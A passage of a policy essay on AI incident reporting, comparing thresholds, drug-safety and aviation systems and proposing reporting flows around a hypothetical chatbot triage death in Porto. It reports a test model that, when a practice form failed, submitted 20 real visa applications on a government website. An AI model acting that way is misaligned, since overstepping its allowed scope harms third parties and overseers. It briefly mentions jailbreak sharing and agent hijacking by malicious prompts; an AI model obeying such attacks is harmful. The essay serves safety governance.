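SB 53 sets precise thresholds for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). Gomez and colleagues criticize these with the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but meets neither threshold. Their criticism is fair, but they make the thresholds sound more general than they are, when they matter for only two of the law's four kinds of incident. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident even if only one person is injured.

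DORA's thresholds are somewhere in between. Gomez and colleagues cite several, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two member states, and losses above €100,000. Meeting just one of these is normally not enough. According to the European Commission's text, an incident must affect critical services and also meet either one specified threshold or at least two of the others.

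A bank can count the customers who couldn't log in and the hours its payment system was down. A chatbot that gives bad advice is still running normally, so it has no downtime to measure. Its builder could count the people who asked about chest pain, but not the ones who followed the advice.

Precise rules can also create loopholes. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies used the exemption even when hackers had also stolen the encryption key. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study in which consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

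### Harm without a clear beginning

A reporting deadline needs a starting date, which some harms don't have. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000. That share grew between late 2024 and late 2025.

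Gomez and colleagues call such harms *standing conditions*. If a law treated them as incidents, companies would have to report them every day and officials would stop reading the reports, but otherwise nobody would report them at all. Some of the 500,000 users would have been ill anyway, and some may have been better off for having a chatbot to talk to, so the figure is not a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed.

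Finance also offers a partial answer. Banks expect some fraud every month and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, with agreed categories of harm, continuous monitoring, and reports when the numbers rise abnormally.

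Suppose a provider handles a steady one million conversations a week, and its classifier normally flags 700 of them for signs of a mental health crisis. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 26 in either direction (the square root of 700), so a week with 850 flags would be very unusual and worth a report. Whenever the provider changed classifiers, it would need to run the old one alongside the new one for a while to keep the counts comparable.

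The comparison with fraud is also limited because a bank knows how much money is missing, whereas a model provider has to infer distress from text and can't follow a user who switches to another service. A steady number of cases can be a problem as well as a sudden rise, for example if 700 people a week were already getting dangerous advice. Someone other than the provider should probably decide what level is tolerable.

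### Detection asymmetry

Several of these gaps stem from a problem that Gomez and colleagues call *detection asymmetry*. The AI developer usually sees the hazard but can't confirm that anyone was harmed, while the people who see the harm can't see its cause. In the Porto case, the model provider has the model's answer about chest pain, and the hospital has the diagnosis.

One argument for mandatory reporting is that the companies with the best view of the hazard also have the least incentive to disclose it. A legal duty would help with the incentive, but it can't make a company report harm it doesn't know about. For the duty to be useful, either the hazard itself would have to trigger it, or someone would have to tell the company about the harm.

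The asymmetry is also less clear when two companies build the product. If the Lisbon company's software removes a warning from the model's answer, the provider can't see the hazard either. Sometimes no AI company detects the incident. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors identified the Russian influence campaigns in the test, and Gomez and colleagues concede that pooling every developer's data would not have revealed them.

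### Drug safety: many small reports

Drug companies face much the same problem. They know what is in a pill, but patients take it at home and see their own doctors if they feel ill. After the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug for pregnant women caused severe birth defects, the WHO set up an international monitoring programme in 1968. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* describes how patients, health workers and companies report suspected side effects to a national centre, which reviews them and sends the reports to VigiBase, a world database in Uppsala, Sweden.

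VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). Consumers had sent 41.2% and physicians 39.7%, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines and reports that don't identify the type of reporter. So ordinary people report harm in large numbers when they have somewhere to report it. But coverage is very uneven, with the Americas supplying 43.7% of the reports and Africa 1.6%.

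A single report proves little, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. *Evaluation of the safety profile of rotavirus vaccines* notes that such reports can't establish a cause but can reveal unusual patterns. One common method for finding these patterns is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which compares how often a symptom appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about other drugs.

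The same calculation would work for language models. Suppose a database has 200 reports about one model, 12 of which concern false reassurance about chest pain, and 9,000 reports about other models, 90 of which concern the same problem.

*PRR = (12 ÷ 200) ÷ (90 ÷ 9,000) = 6% ÷ 1% = 6*

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 10.8. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a result as a signal if the bottom of the interval is above 1 and there are at least five reports, so this one qualifies. The ratio can be calculated without knowing the number of conversations, unlike a rate of harm. But a newspaper story about one model could prompt a burst of similar complaints and raise its ratio.

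The method depends on reports that name the right product. A patient can read a drug's name on the box, but the patient in Porto knows only the clinic's chatbot, not the model behind it. If three chatbots use the same model under different names, a database might list three products with four complaints each, and none would reach the minimum of five. Even a report that names the model may not be enough, because a pill usually stays the same for years, while the provider can update the model and each builder adds its own instructions.

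Drug safety centres also share a standard vocabulary of thousands of symptom terms. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI needs agreed categories like these before anyone can set useful triggers. Even with a shared vocabulary, duplicates are a problem. VigiBase contains more than half of the reports in the main American drug database, so a researcher who uses both without checking for duplicates could easily count the same patient twice.

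### Aviation: one inquiry for several countries

Aviation brings the people who hold different evidence into the same investigation. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where an accident happens leads the inquiry and must notify the countries where the aircraft is registered, where its operator is based, and where it was designed and built. Each of these countries can appoint an accredited representative. According to guidance from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025), the representatives' rights include examining the wreckage, seeing all relevant evidence, attending when investigators read the flight recorders, and commenting on the draft report.

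A representative can bring advisers from the manufacturer. The representative and advisers must give the investigators all the relevant information they have, and may not reveal findings without the lead country's consent. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, says the country of manufacture or design should be present when investigators read the recorders because that country has the expertise and the data may reveal a fault in the aircraft.

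Suppose a patient in Madrid dies after using the Lisbon company's chatbot. Under similar rules, Spain would lead the inquiry and notify Portugal and the United States. The American representative could bring an engineer from the model provider, who would learn about the death and see the builder's prompt. The Spanish investigators would learn how the model behaves elsewhere. Sharing this information would remove much of the detection asymmetry in this case. The provider would also have less control over the inquiry than OpenAI had over METR's investigation.

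Annex 13 also deals with delay and disagreement, as the international pilots' federation summarizes in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (IFALPA, 2026). An entitled country can ask to take over the investigation if the lead country neither investigates nor delegates, and should go ahead if it gets no answer within 30 days. The final report should appear within 12 months if possible. If investigators reject a participating country's comments, they should append them to the report.

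An aircraft accident is hard to overlook, but a heart attack at home doesn't look like an AI incident, even if an AI system contributed to it. Investigators can also identify an aircraft's manufacturer from its registration. Flight recorders are designed to survive a crash, while a model provider may delete its ordinary API logs after 30 days. Aviation investigators should publish a preliminary report on a prominent accident at about the same point.

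The number of incidents is another difficulty. The AAIB typically sends representatives or experts to about 50 to 100 overseas investigations a year. A system of that size could handle a few deaths or a major failure, but not every complaint about a chatbot. AI also has no equivalent treaty or organisation. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents.

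### Why people report, or don't

None of these systems works unless people send in reports. Wei and Heim studied nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that reporting systems rarely work both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them, because people who fear a fine tend not to report them.

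The best-known system for learning from incidents is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the US aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The regulator also involved the industry in designing the system from the start.

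Those features alone were not enough for the railways. The US rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. They also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

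Near misses are probably the most useful incidents such a system could collect, because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A nurse in Porto who catches a dangerous answer in time could therefore help the Lisbon company learn a good deal by reporting it, and she has less reason to fear blame than after a death.

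She would also need somewhere convenient to report it. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. This suggests that most complaints about a chatbot will go to the clinic or the builder. Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from several groups, as the pesticide system does with farm workers, doctors, poison centres and others. They also warn that too many separate systems cause trouble, citing American cybersecurity, which has at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies.

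Their evidence is almost entirely American, and they did not try to calculate whether AI incident reporting would be worth its cost. They do cite a study from another field, in which requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%.

Lawsuits are the hardest problem. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers couldn't obtain the report. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records. If a builder turned off its logs, neither a regulator nor the patient's family could find out what the chatbot said. But if the law kept every report out of court, the family might lose evidence it needs to claim compensation. One compromise would protect reports of near misses but let courts obtain the original logs and prompts after someone has been hurt.

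## The information each party would need to send

In the Porto triage example, the model provider's reporting period starts only if someone tells the provider about the death. The Lisbon company could do this in one sentence, but no AI law in the EU, the American states or Vietnam expressly requires it to.

Those laws also don't give the provider a deadline for warning its other customers once it finds the fault. The table sets out a design with five routes for sending information. Except in the fourth row, the time limits are suggestions. They are similar to those in existing rules, such as the 24 hours that the European Commission's draft guidance gives a hospital to inform its supplier.

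| Flow | Trigger | Minimum contents | Time limit | Who may read it | Required now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder or deployer to model provider | Suspicion that a response contributed to a death or serious injury, or nearly did | The harm, request ID, model version, time, and a request to keep the record | 24 hours | The provider's incident staff; the cloud reseller if it holds the log | Not expressly by AI law; a contract could require it |
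| Model provider to exposed builders | The provider reproduces the fault, or two unrelated builders report it | Model version, conditions that bring out the fault, failure rate, workaround | 24 hours if lives are at risk, otherwise a week | Builders on that version, and later the public | The EU requires general documentation, but sets no deadline for a warning |
| Model provider to model provider | A fault or attack that probably affects other models | Test prompts, results and any fix, without customer data | A week | Safety staff at the other providers | No; six companies share some risks voluntarily |
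| Company to authority | Serious harm, or a listed event such as stolen weights | The first report described below | 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the law | The authority, and other agencies the law names | Yes, for some companies and some harms |
| Authority to authority | The product or model is in use in another country | A summary with the model version, without personal data | 72 hours | Named authorities that promise confidentiality | Partly inside the EU; no general duty beyond it |

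### The fields of a first report

A first report should be short enough to write the same day and exact enough for the recipient to find the right API call. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for reports to an outside body. An initial report would contain only what the reporter can reasonably supply, with dates and numbers marked as known, estimated or unknown. The body would then assign the report an ID to link it to any follow-ups.

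The template has seventeen fields marked with an asterisk, apparently the compulsory ones. They include the model's name and version, with no option for "unknown", so a hospital that doesn't know which model its software uses could be unable to complete the form. The template also has no field for a request ID or the system prompt. A model provider needs the request ID to find the call quickly, though an authority can do without it at first because it has no logs to search.

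The table below combines the template with the missing items, using invented details for the triage case.

| Field | Entry for the Porto death | In the template? |
|---|---|---|
| Report type and incident ID | Initial; ID to follow | Yes |
| Reporter and contact | Safety lead at the Lisbon company, with a weekend phone number | Yes, though contact details are optional |
| Time of the event and of its detection | 3 March 2028, 14:12 universal time; detected 13 March | Dates only |
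| Model name and exact version | Dated version from the builder's log, or "unknown" | Yes, but without "unknown" |
| Model provider and reseller | American provider, bought through a cloud platform | No |
| Request ID | The ID logged with the API call | No |
| Prompt configuration | Fingerprint of the system prompt, its last change, model settings | Partly, under deployment configuration |
| What the system did | Ranked a man with chest pain as non-urgent | Yes |
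| Harm | One death (known) | Yes |
| Suspected cause and confidence | Model or prompt; low confidence before any replay | Cause only |
| Evidence and its expiry | Builder's log saved; provider's copy due for deletion on 2 April | No |
| Others informed | Hospital and Portuguese authority | No |

The fingerprint is a hash of the prompt. If the company hands over the full prompt a month later, an investigator can hash it again and check that nobody has edited it.

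The report needs two entries for confidence, because the company may be almost certain that it has found the right call but much less sure that the ranking changed the outcome. With a single entry, a reader might mistake doubt about the man's chances of survival for doubt about the log.

All five flows should use the same incident ID. Otherwise, an authority that receives reports from the hospital, the builder and the provider may count one death as three. Duplicate reports are useful when someone can match them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, in which air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports in the US regulator's database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

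### Telling the model provider

The builder should write to the provider before it investigates, because the record may be gone by the time the investigation ends. The message can be short: "A patient has died, and we suspect this response played a part. Please keep the request, the response and any classifier results." It doesn't need the patient's name, but it should include the hospital's instruction to preserve the data, since the provider holds the data on the hospital's behalf.

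The provider should reply within a day and say whether it still has the record, exactly which model version produced the output, and whether anyone else has reported something similar. A builder that bought access through a cloud platform should send the same message to the reseller, which may hold the only log. Under zero data retention there may be nothing to preserve, but the provider could still test the model version for the fault.

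Contracts could establish this flow sooner than legislation. From December 2027, the AI Act will require a written agreement for high-risk systems, and that agreement could oblige the builder to report harm. A provider could also put this duty in its standard API terms, which would cover customers in many countries at once. The provider would struggle to enforce the clause because it would rarely know about harm that a builder didn't report. The clause would still give a builder's lawyers a reason to recommend disclosure.

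A builder that runs an open model on its own servers may have no provider to notify. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A reporting system that relies on API providers would miss such a worm.

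### Warning the other builders

Once the provider has reproduced the fault, it has to decide whom to warn. From API traffic, it can list every account that called the affected version, but not what each was for. Suppose 4,000 builders use that version and 30 of them make tools for hospitals. The provider can phone those 30 if it asked about intended use at sign-up. Otherwise it has to email all 4,000, and most will come to assume that its safety warnings don't apply to them.

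A useful warning might state that this model version ranked chest pain as non-urgent in 12 of 200 runs with a system prompt instruction to keep waiting times short, and in none of 200 runs without it. A builder could check its own prompt the same day. The warning would not need to name the hospital or the Lisbon company. Resellers would have to forward the warning to customers who bought access through them.

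*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU AI Act already requires disclosures to companies further down the supply chain. But general documentation of a model's limits is different from an urgent message about a death. The report also describes a broader idea, shared flaw disclosure, in which one finding reaches everyone who may need to act on it.

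Their example is an image model that readily generates child sexual abuse material. The companies that supplied its training images should check them for real abuse images, and developers who build applications on the model should check whether those applications produce similar output. Developers of other models may also need to know, since prompts that get round one model's safeguards often work on others. Those who can fix a flaw would hear about it before the public does. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the same channels could carry information about incidents.

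Outside testers would supply many of these findings, unless the risks deter them. Companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of testing, so a tester who reports a flaw may lose their account or even be sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a *safe harbor*, a legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith.

The proposal suits flaws that a tester can reproduce, such as the bear's advice on matches. It is less useful when the first sign of a problem is a patient's death, because someone must connect the death to a model before there is a flaw to disclose.

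### What model providers share with each other

By late 2026, model providers had a working channel in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants, including Amazon and Microsoft. All six may use the shared information only for safety and security, such as improving tests, safeguards or incident response plans. Under the agreement, members have exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum also planned a trial with AI companies outside its membership.

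The agreement counts weaknesses that affect a model's "intended functionality" as vulnerabilities, and a lawyer could argue that this covers a tendency to reassure patients with chest pain. But the forum's examples are all attacks, so the company that found the triage fault probably wouldn't share it with other providers. If another provider's model had the same weakness, a hospital that switched to it after the death could have the same problem again.

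The companies could fairly easily extend the agreement to cover dangerous mistakes, because they could exchange test prompts without sharing any customer data. Sharing the names of suspended builders would be harder to defend. It might have stopped FoloToy from quietly moving to another model, but competitors that jointly refuse a customer can break antitrust law, and a builder suspended by mistake could lose access to every major model.

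A second industry body may follow. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the three companies were planning one modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal regulator. The new body could write one incident clause for all its members' API terms, so that builders wouldn't need a different form for each model.

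### Reports to authorities

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a system for the United States with three kinds of report. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could voluntarily report others, and the public would have a separate channel. A national framework would set the minimum contents of a report, which each agency could adapt to its field. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. AI systems might also carry automatic recorders, like those on aircraft, that save technical data when something goes wrong.

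They argue for combining the three by drawing on experience in other sectors. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare, while transport had investigators who could turn reports into safety rules. In the Porto case, the public channel matters most, because the patient's family could use it even if the hospital and the builder reported nothing.

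The proposal does not cover reporting between companies, though. Dixon and Frase consider only reports to independent outside bodies and leave aside the complaints that companies collect about their own products. Reports of a death could therefore reach the authority through all three channels without anyone telling the model provider. Bommasani and colleagues also favour compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, but they would let agencies pass anonymised findings to other companies that could benefit, which would partly solve the problem.

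Existing rules still focus on the largest developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Californian officials considered the Hugging Face break-in below the state's threshold for compulsory reporting. OpenAI did report it under the EU's rules, but those rules don't require an independent investigation.

The White House began to demand reports in October 2026, after an incident described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them.

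Anthropic itself had told the government. The White House's AI task force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for AI labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. A process for AI labs may work well for runaway tests, where the lab holds most of the evidence, but it gives a builder or a hospital no obvious role.

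### Reports between authorities

Once the Portuguese authority receives a report, it must notify the Commission. Authorities in Brazil or Singapore, whose hospitals may use the same model, would have no right to a copy. The AI Act allows but does not require the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements.

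Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for AI incident reporting on 28 October 2026. He presented it at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He argued that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that the pilot would be voluntary, cover near misses as well as failures, and begin with common incident categories and a secure way to report. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow but set no timetable.

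Common incident categories would help, because the definitions of a "serious incident" in Portugal and a "critical safety incident" in California barely overlap. A field for the exact model version would help even more, because two regulators who know that the same model was involved can compare deaths that they classify differently. They would learn little from matching categories if the products were unrelated.

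### Incident reports from AI agents

Some future incidents will involve agents that interact mostly with other software, with no person watching. Chan and colleagues propose tools that would let agents file incident reports themselves. If one company's agent sends a malicious prompt that takes over another company's agent, the first company may never see the damage, but the second agent, or a third that interacts with it, might be able to report the incident. Such reports could also reveal problems with agents that people run on their own computers, where no provider monitors them.

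Chan and colleagues describe three parts to such a system: tools for collecting evidence and filing reports, filters to remove worthless reports, and a way to analyse the rest at scale. An ID for each agent would help an investigator find the one responsible. For example, a bed-management agent at a hospital in Porto might detect that the triage tool had ranked a man as non-urgent minutes after his heart trace triggered an alarm. The agent could file a report with the time and request ID while he was still in the waiting room.

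That would be far quicker than a review ten days after his death, and might save him. But the agent could run on the same model as the triage tool and make the same mistake. Attackers could also flood the system with convincing false reports to distract officials from a real incident. Chan and colleagues suggest tying agents to real people or companies to discourage this. For now, an agent's report would be better as an alert to a nurse than as a filing with a regulator.

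### The Porto death with all five flows

Suppose the five flows exist in March 2028 and everyone meets the deadlines. The hospital's reviewers link the patient's death to the tool's ranking at 10:00 on Monday 13 March.

| Time | Message | Would the law as it now stands require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14 March, 10:00 | The hospital informs the Lisbon company and the Portuguese authority | Yes |
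| Tuesday 14 March, 16:00 | The company tells the model provider that a patient has died and sends the request ID | No |
| Wednesday 15 March, 16:00 | The provider confirms that it has saved the record, 18 days before deletion | No |
| Thursday 16 March | The company sends its first report to the authority, which notifies the Commission | Yes |
| Monday 20 March | The provider reproduces the fault and warns 30 builders of hospital tools | No |
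| Wednesday 22 March | The provider sends its test prompts to other model providers | No |
| Friday 24 March | Last day for the provider's first report to the AI Office | Yes, with the date set by the EU's voluntary Code |
| Monday 27 March | The AI Office sends a summary to authorities in Brazil and Singapore | No |

The model provider's ten-day period starts with the company's message at 16:00 on Tuesday. If the company sends no message, contact from the AI Office would also start the period. The AI Office could have contacted the provider the day after the company's report of 16 March if that report had named the model. The Commission could make this possible by adding a field for the model's name to its draft form.

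The warning to the 30 builders probably matters more than any of the reports to authorities. Suppose each builder's tool assesses ten patients with chest pain a day and wrongly ranks 1% of them as non-urgent. Across all 30 tools, that makes three dangerous errors a day, or about 540 over the six months that the version might otherwise stay in use. Nurses would catch many of them, but without having been warned to look for them.

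### Objections to wider sharing

A five-person company in Lisbon has no safety department, so a new duty could burden it more than it burdens OpenAI. But the first message takes little work, because software can record the request ID, version and time automatically. Storage is also small, since a million exchanges of 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company has to do the work of reporting only when something has gone wrong. Investigation takes more work, since a doctor who spends a minute on each of 600 replays needs ten hours. The provider could fairly take on some of the investigation, because its other customers benefit from the result.

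Patients may object to their conversations being shared more widely. The design requires no extra monitoring, since nobody looks for a conversation until someone has reported harm, and the first message can contain an ID instead of the text. But a summary such as "A man with chest pain, Porto, 3 March" may still identify the patient to anyone who knew him, so summaries for other countries should leave out the hospital and the exact date. The builder also has to keep logs that it might otherwise have deleted.

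Trade secrets are easier to protect. A report can at first include a fingerprint of the system prompt instead of the prompt itself, and a provider can describe a fault without revealing how it trained the model. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies can give sensitive details to a government in confidence if it stores them securely. The provider may worry more about losing customers who hear about the fault, but that risk doesn't make the fault a trade secret, and hospitals have a strong claim to the information.

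The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must already have analysed the cause. A first message that doesn't require a cause avoids this problem. The Forum also warns that broad definitions would bury serious incidents under trivial ones. To prevent this, a provider can automatically reject messages whose request ID doesn't exist and sort the rest by harm. If 10,000 valid messages arrive in a month and 5% concern serious harm, staff would have about 17 urgent cases a day. Patients have no request IDs, so their complaints would still have to go through the clinic or an authority.

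Fear of liability is much harder to answer. When the Lisbon company writes that it suspects its tool contributed to a death, it creates a document that the family's lawyer will want to read. The parties can agree that the message is not an admission of fault, and regulators can promise not to fine anyone merely for sending it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests separate systems for learning and for accountability. That would work for near misses but not after a death, when the family needs the same facts as the engineers. No answer to this fear is fully convincing, and some builders will follow their lawyers' advice to stay silent.

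Model providers have a similar incentive. A message about a death triggers a reporting duty, so a provider might prefer not to receive it. The Frontier Model Forum advises against sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger such duties, because companies would then share less. In this design the trigger is intentional. But because it gives providers a reason to avoid these messages, they shouldn't be free to decide whether to offer a channel for them. Messages about near misses could stay outside the reporting duty, so that companies are less reluctant to share them.

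Finally, much of the design depends on the goodwill of foreign companies. The EU has some leverage because American providers want to sell there and the Commission can fine them. A small country without such a law can ask its hospitals to buy only from providers that accept the reporting clause, but one hospital is a minor customer and may have no better model to choose. Wong's pilot would connect governments, but because it is voluntary, it can't force a company in California to answer a question from Hanoi or Nairobi. This objection has no convincing reply for countries with neither a large market nor an agreement with the provider's government.
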